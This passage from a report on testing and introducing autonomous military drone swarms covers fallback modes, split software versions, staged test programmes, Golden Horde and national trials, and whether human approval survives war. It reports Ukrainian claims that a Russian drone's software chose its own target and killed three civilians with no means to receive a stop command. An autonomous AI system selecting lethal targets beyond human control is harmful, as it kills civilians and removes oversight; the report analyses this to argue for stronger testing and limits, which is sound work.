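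Testers should trigger fallback mode in one drone, in half the group and in the whole group. Switching half the group may be the hardest case, because drones following two sets of rules then share the same space. A group of 20 identical drones has 21 possible splits between normal and fallback mode, so testers can try them all, but the result also depends on where the affected drones are in the formation.

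### Different software on different drones

An army could reduce common-mode failures, in which one fault affects every drone, by splitting its drones between software versions written by two independent teams. For example, a swarm might have 20 drones, and each version might have a 1 in 100 chance per mission of a fault that makes every drone using it attack the wrong targets. All 20 drones would fail together on one mission in 100 if they used the same version, but on only one in 10,000 if ten used each version and the faults were independent.

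Dividing a swarm of 20 drones evenly between two versions makes it less likely that all 20 fail together, but it doesn't reduce the average harm. If a fault disables every drone of a given version on about one mission in 100, a swarm with only one version loses all 20 drones at that rate, while a swarm with two loses ten drones on about one mission in 50. An average of 0.2 drones fail per mission in both cases. Using two versions can also make the swarm less useful. If a mission needs 15 working drones, a fault in either version ends it, so the chance of failure doubles from about 1% to 2%.

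Varied software reduces the average harm from recognition errors only if the versions check each other. In the earlier example of the missile launchers, about 15% of flagged vehicles were launchers. If two independent versions both have to flag a vehicle, this rises to about 77%, though the drones then find 81% of the launchers instead of 90%. But if the two versions share four-fifths of their mistakes, perhaps because both teams trained on the same pictures, only about 17% of flagged vehicles are launchers.

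Variety also creates new interactions. A swarm with one version has one kind of pair to test, two versions make three kinds, and four make ten. The two teams may also interpret the same message differently. If one version treats a broadcast position as where a drone is now, and the other as where it will be in two seconds, both versions can pass their own tests and the drones can still collide. Using different versions in separate swarms avoids this problem and still prevents one fault from grounding every swarm.

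Using different airframes does not protect a swarm from a fault in software that all its drones share. Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield* describes a December 2025 demonstration of a hybrid swarm, presented as a step towards mixing drones from several makers. If all the drones in such a mixed swarm run Auterion's software, a fault in it could still affect them all.

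Updates also tend to make drones more alike. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the company whose recognition software was used in the Swedish test, describes a system that can send a new model to entire swarms without manual work. The system can also combine what units in different places have learned into one shared model. It could spread a mistake as quickly as it spreads improvements. An army could test each update on one unarmed group before sending it to the rest.

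### Introducing a swarm in steps

Limits are most useful if an army loosens them only as the evidence improves. The numbers in this plan are illustrative, and a real programme would base them on its own break-even rate:

| Step | Permitted use | Evidence needed to go on | What sends the programme back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 unarmed drones on a closed range | 60 group flights without a collision, some in strong wind and under jamming, with working stop commands and fallback modes | A collision, a drone outside its area or a failed stop command |
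| 2 | 5 unarmed drones searching with troops | 300 group flights without a collision, with a check of every target the drones propose | The same, or several drones proposing the same wrong target |
| 3 | 5 armed drones in an area without civilians or friendly troops, with approval for each attack | 300 missions without an attack on an unapproved target | Any unapproved attack, or a serious failure that nobody can explain |
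| 4 | 10 drones, then 20 | Steps 1 to 3 again at each size | The same, or errors that grow faster with size than predicted |

Sixty flights without a failure indicate a failure rate below about 5%, and 300 indicate a rate below 1%. Three swarms flying five times a day could finish the first three steps in 44 days, if nothing went wrong.

Before the programme starts, the army should decide which events will send it back, because people under pressure can explain away almost any near miss afterwards. The list must include only serious events. If a harmless event that happens on one flight in 100 sends the programme back each time, the programme has only a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without being sent back, and the swarm may never leave the range.

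How far back the programme goes after a failure should depend on the cause. A worn motor needs a repair and perhaps a few more flights. If the drones reacted to one another in a way nobody can explain, the evidence from the earlier steps is also in doubt, and the programme should return to step 1.

Testing has to start again with each larger group because it may fail in new ways. A radio channel that can carry 50 messages per second is enough for 20 drones that each broadcast twice a second, but not for 30. Three hundred clean flights with 20 drones would not reveal this problem unless testers had measured how full the channel was. Evidence about single drones, such as how often a motor stops, still applies. Measuring how close the group is to such limits can also show how many drones can safely be added next.

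### Golden Horde and other staged programmes

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested small groups of gliding bombs that exchanged information by radio and divided targets among themselves. These bombs cannot hover or return, but they coordinate much as a swarm does. They chose from what Air & Space Forces Magazine calls a "playbook" of options, within limits planners set beforehand.

| Test | Bombs | Pairs | Result |
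|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 2 | 1 | Both hit a backup location instead of their chosen targets |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | 6 | They divided several targets among themselves and struck in coordination |
| 25 May 2021 | 6, from two aircraft | 15 | The test met its three objectives |

Scott (2021) calls the first test only a partial success. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, the bombs detected a GPS jammer, correctly ruled it out as a lower priority, and agreed on two better targets. But someone had loaded the software incorrectly, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system. The bombs instead flew to a location that planners had chosen for such a case. This fallback limited the damage from a fault that nobody had noticed before the flight.

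Inside Defense quotes the programme's lead investigator as saying the team understood the root cause. The Air Force then went straight to a test with four bombs. MilitaryLeak's *US Air Force Research Laboratory Completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb* (2021) reports that these bombs also dealt with a target that appeared during the flight. AFRL (2021) calls the six-bomb test the final one.

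Doubling the number of bombs from two to four after a failed test was risky but defensible, because the fault lay in how someone had loaded the software. The four-bomb flight was the first in which the bombs steered to targets they had chosen together. If it had failed, engineers might have struggled to tell whether the group size or the repaired connection was to blame. Repeating the test with two bombs first would have separated these causes. The programme caught a basic fault with little loss, but two successful flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

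South Korea's army is gradually increasing the size of the units it tests. The Korea Times' *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (2026) reports that the army began testing a squad of soldiers and uncrewed machines in July, and plans company-sized trials in 2027 and battalion-sized ones in 2028. In its October exercise, a battalion commander ordered the strikes. The published plan sets a year for each step but not the results required to proceed. If the squad trials go badly, the army will be under pressure to start the company trials on time anyway.

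Sweden is initially limiting the type of mission its drone swarms fly, not the number of drones. heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab* says that one soldier can operate up to 100 drones, which will at first carry only reconnaissance equipment. That limits the damage they can do, but 100 drones still form 4,950 pairs that could interact. Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech* mentions a suggestion that the drones could later carry bombs, and the army would then have learned little from unarmed flights about the choice of targets. Norway is buying surveillance drones with swarm functions in small batches and testing them in army units, according to FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*. Buying in small batches lets an army change its plans before it has bought hundreds of drones.

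### Would the limits survive a war?

One objection is that an army will drop these limits once it starts losing battles because of them. Armies face some pressure even in peacetime. Militarnyi's *Sweden tests drone swarm technology* quotes the Swedish defence minister, Pål Jonson, saying that "we will have to take some risks" to build a stronger defence faster than usual.

In the war in Ukraine, jamming gives both sides a reason to do without an operator. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and the debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that, according to Ukrainian investigators, people sent the drone to the area and its software then chose the exact target,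 probably propane tanks. The investigators noted that recovered drones lacked communication antennas, without which a drone cannot receive a stop command.

This account comes from Russia's opponent, and there is no sign that Russia had ever required approval for this type of drone. The account is therefore better evidence that armies will use such weapons than that they abandon limits they once had. It also shows that some limits do little to protect people nearby, since one drone with one warhead killed three.

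Ukraine's use of swarms suggests that human approval of targets can continue in a war. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* quotes an officer whose unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times: "You set the target and they do the rest." People in that unit chose the targets, and the drones decided which of them would attack first and when. We can't tell from one unit's account what others do, and a unit that lost its radio links more often might stop choosing targets.

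An army is also under more pressure to relax some limits than others. Jamming makes human approval hard to get, but it gives the army no added reason to put four warheads on a drone instead of one. An army that expects to drop approval under heavy jamming could decide in advance to tighten the other limits when it does, for example by allowing only five drones, for ten minutes, in an area its own troops have left. It would have to train with those rules before the war, because a commander who has only practised with approval may simply switch off the approval requirement without tightening anything else.
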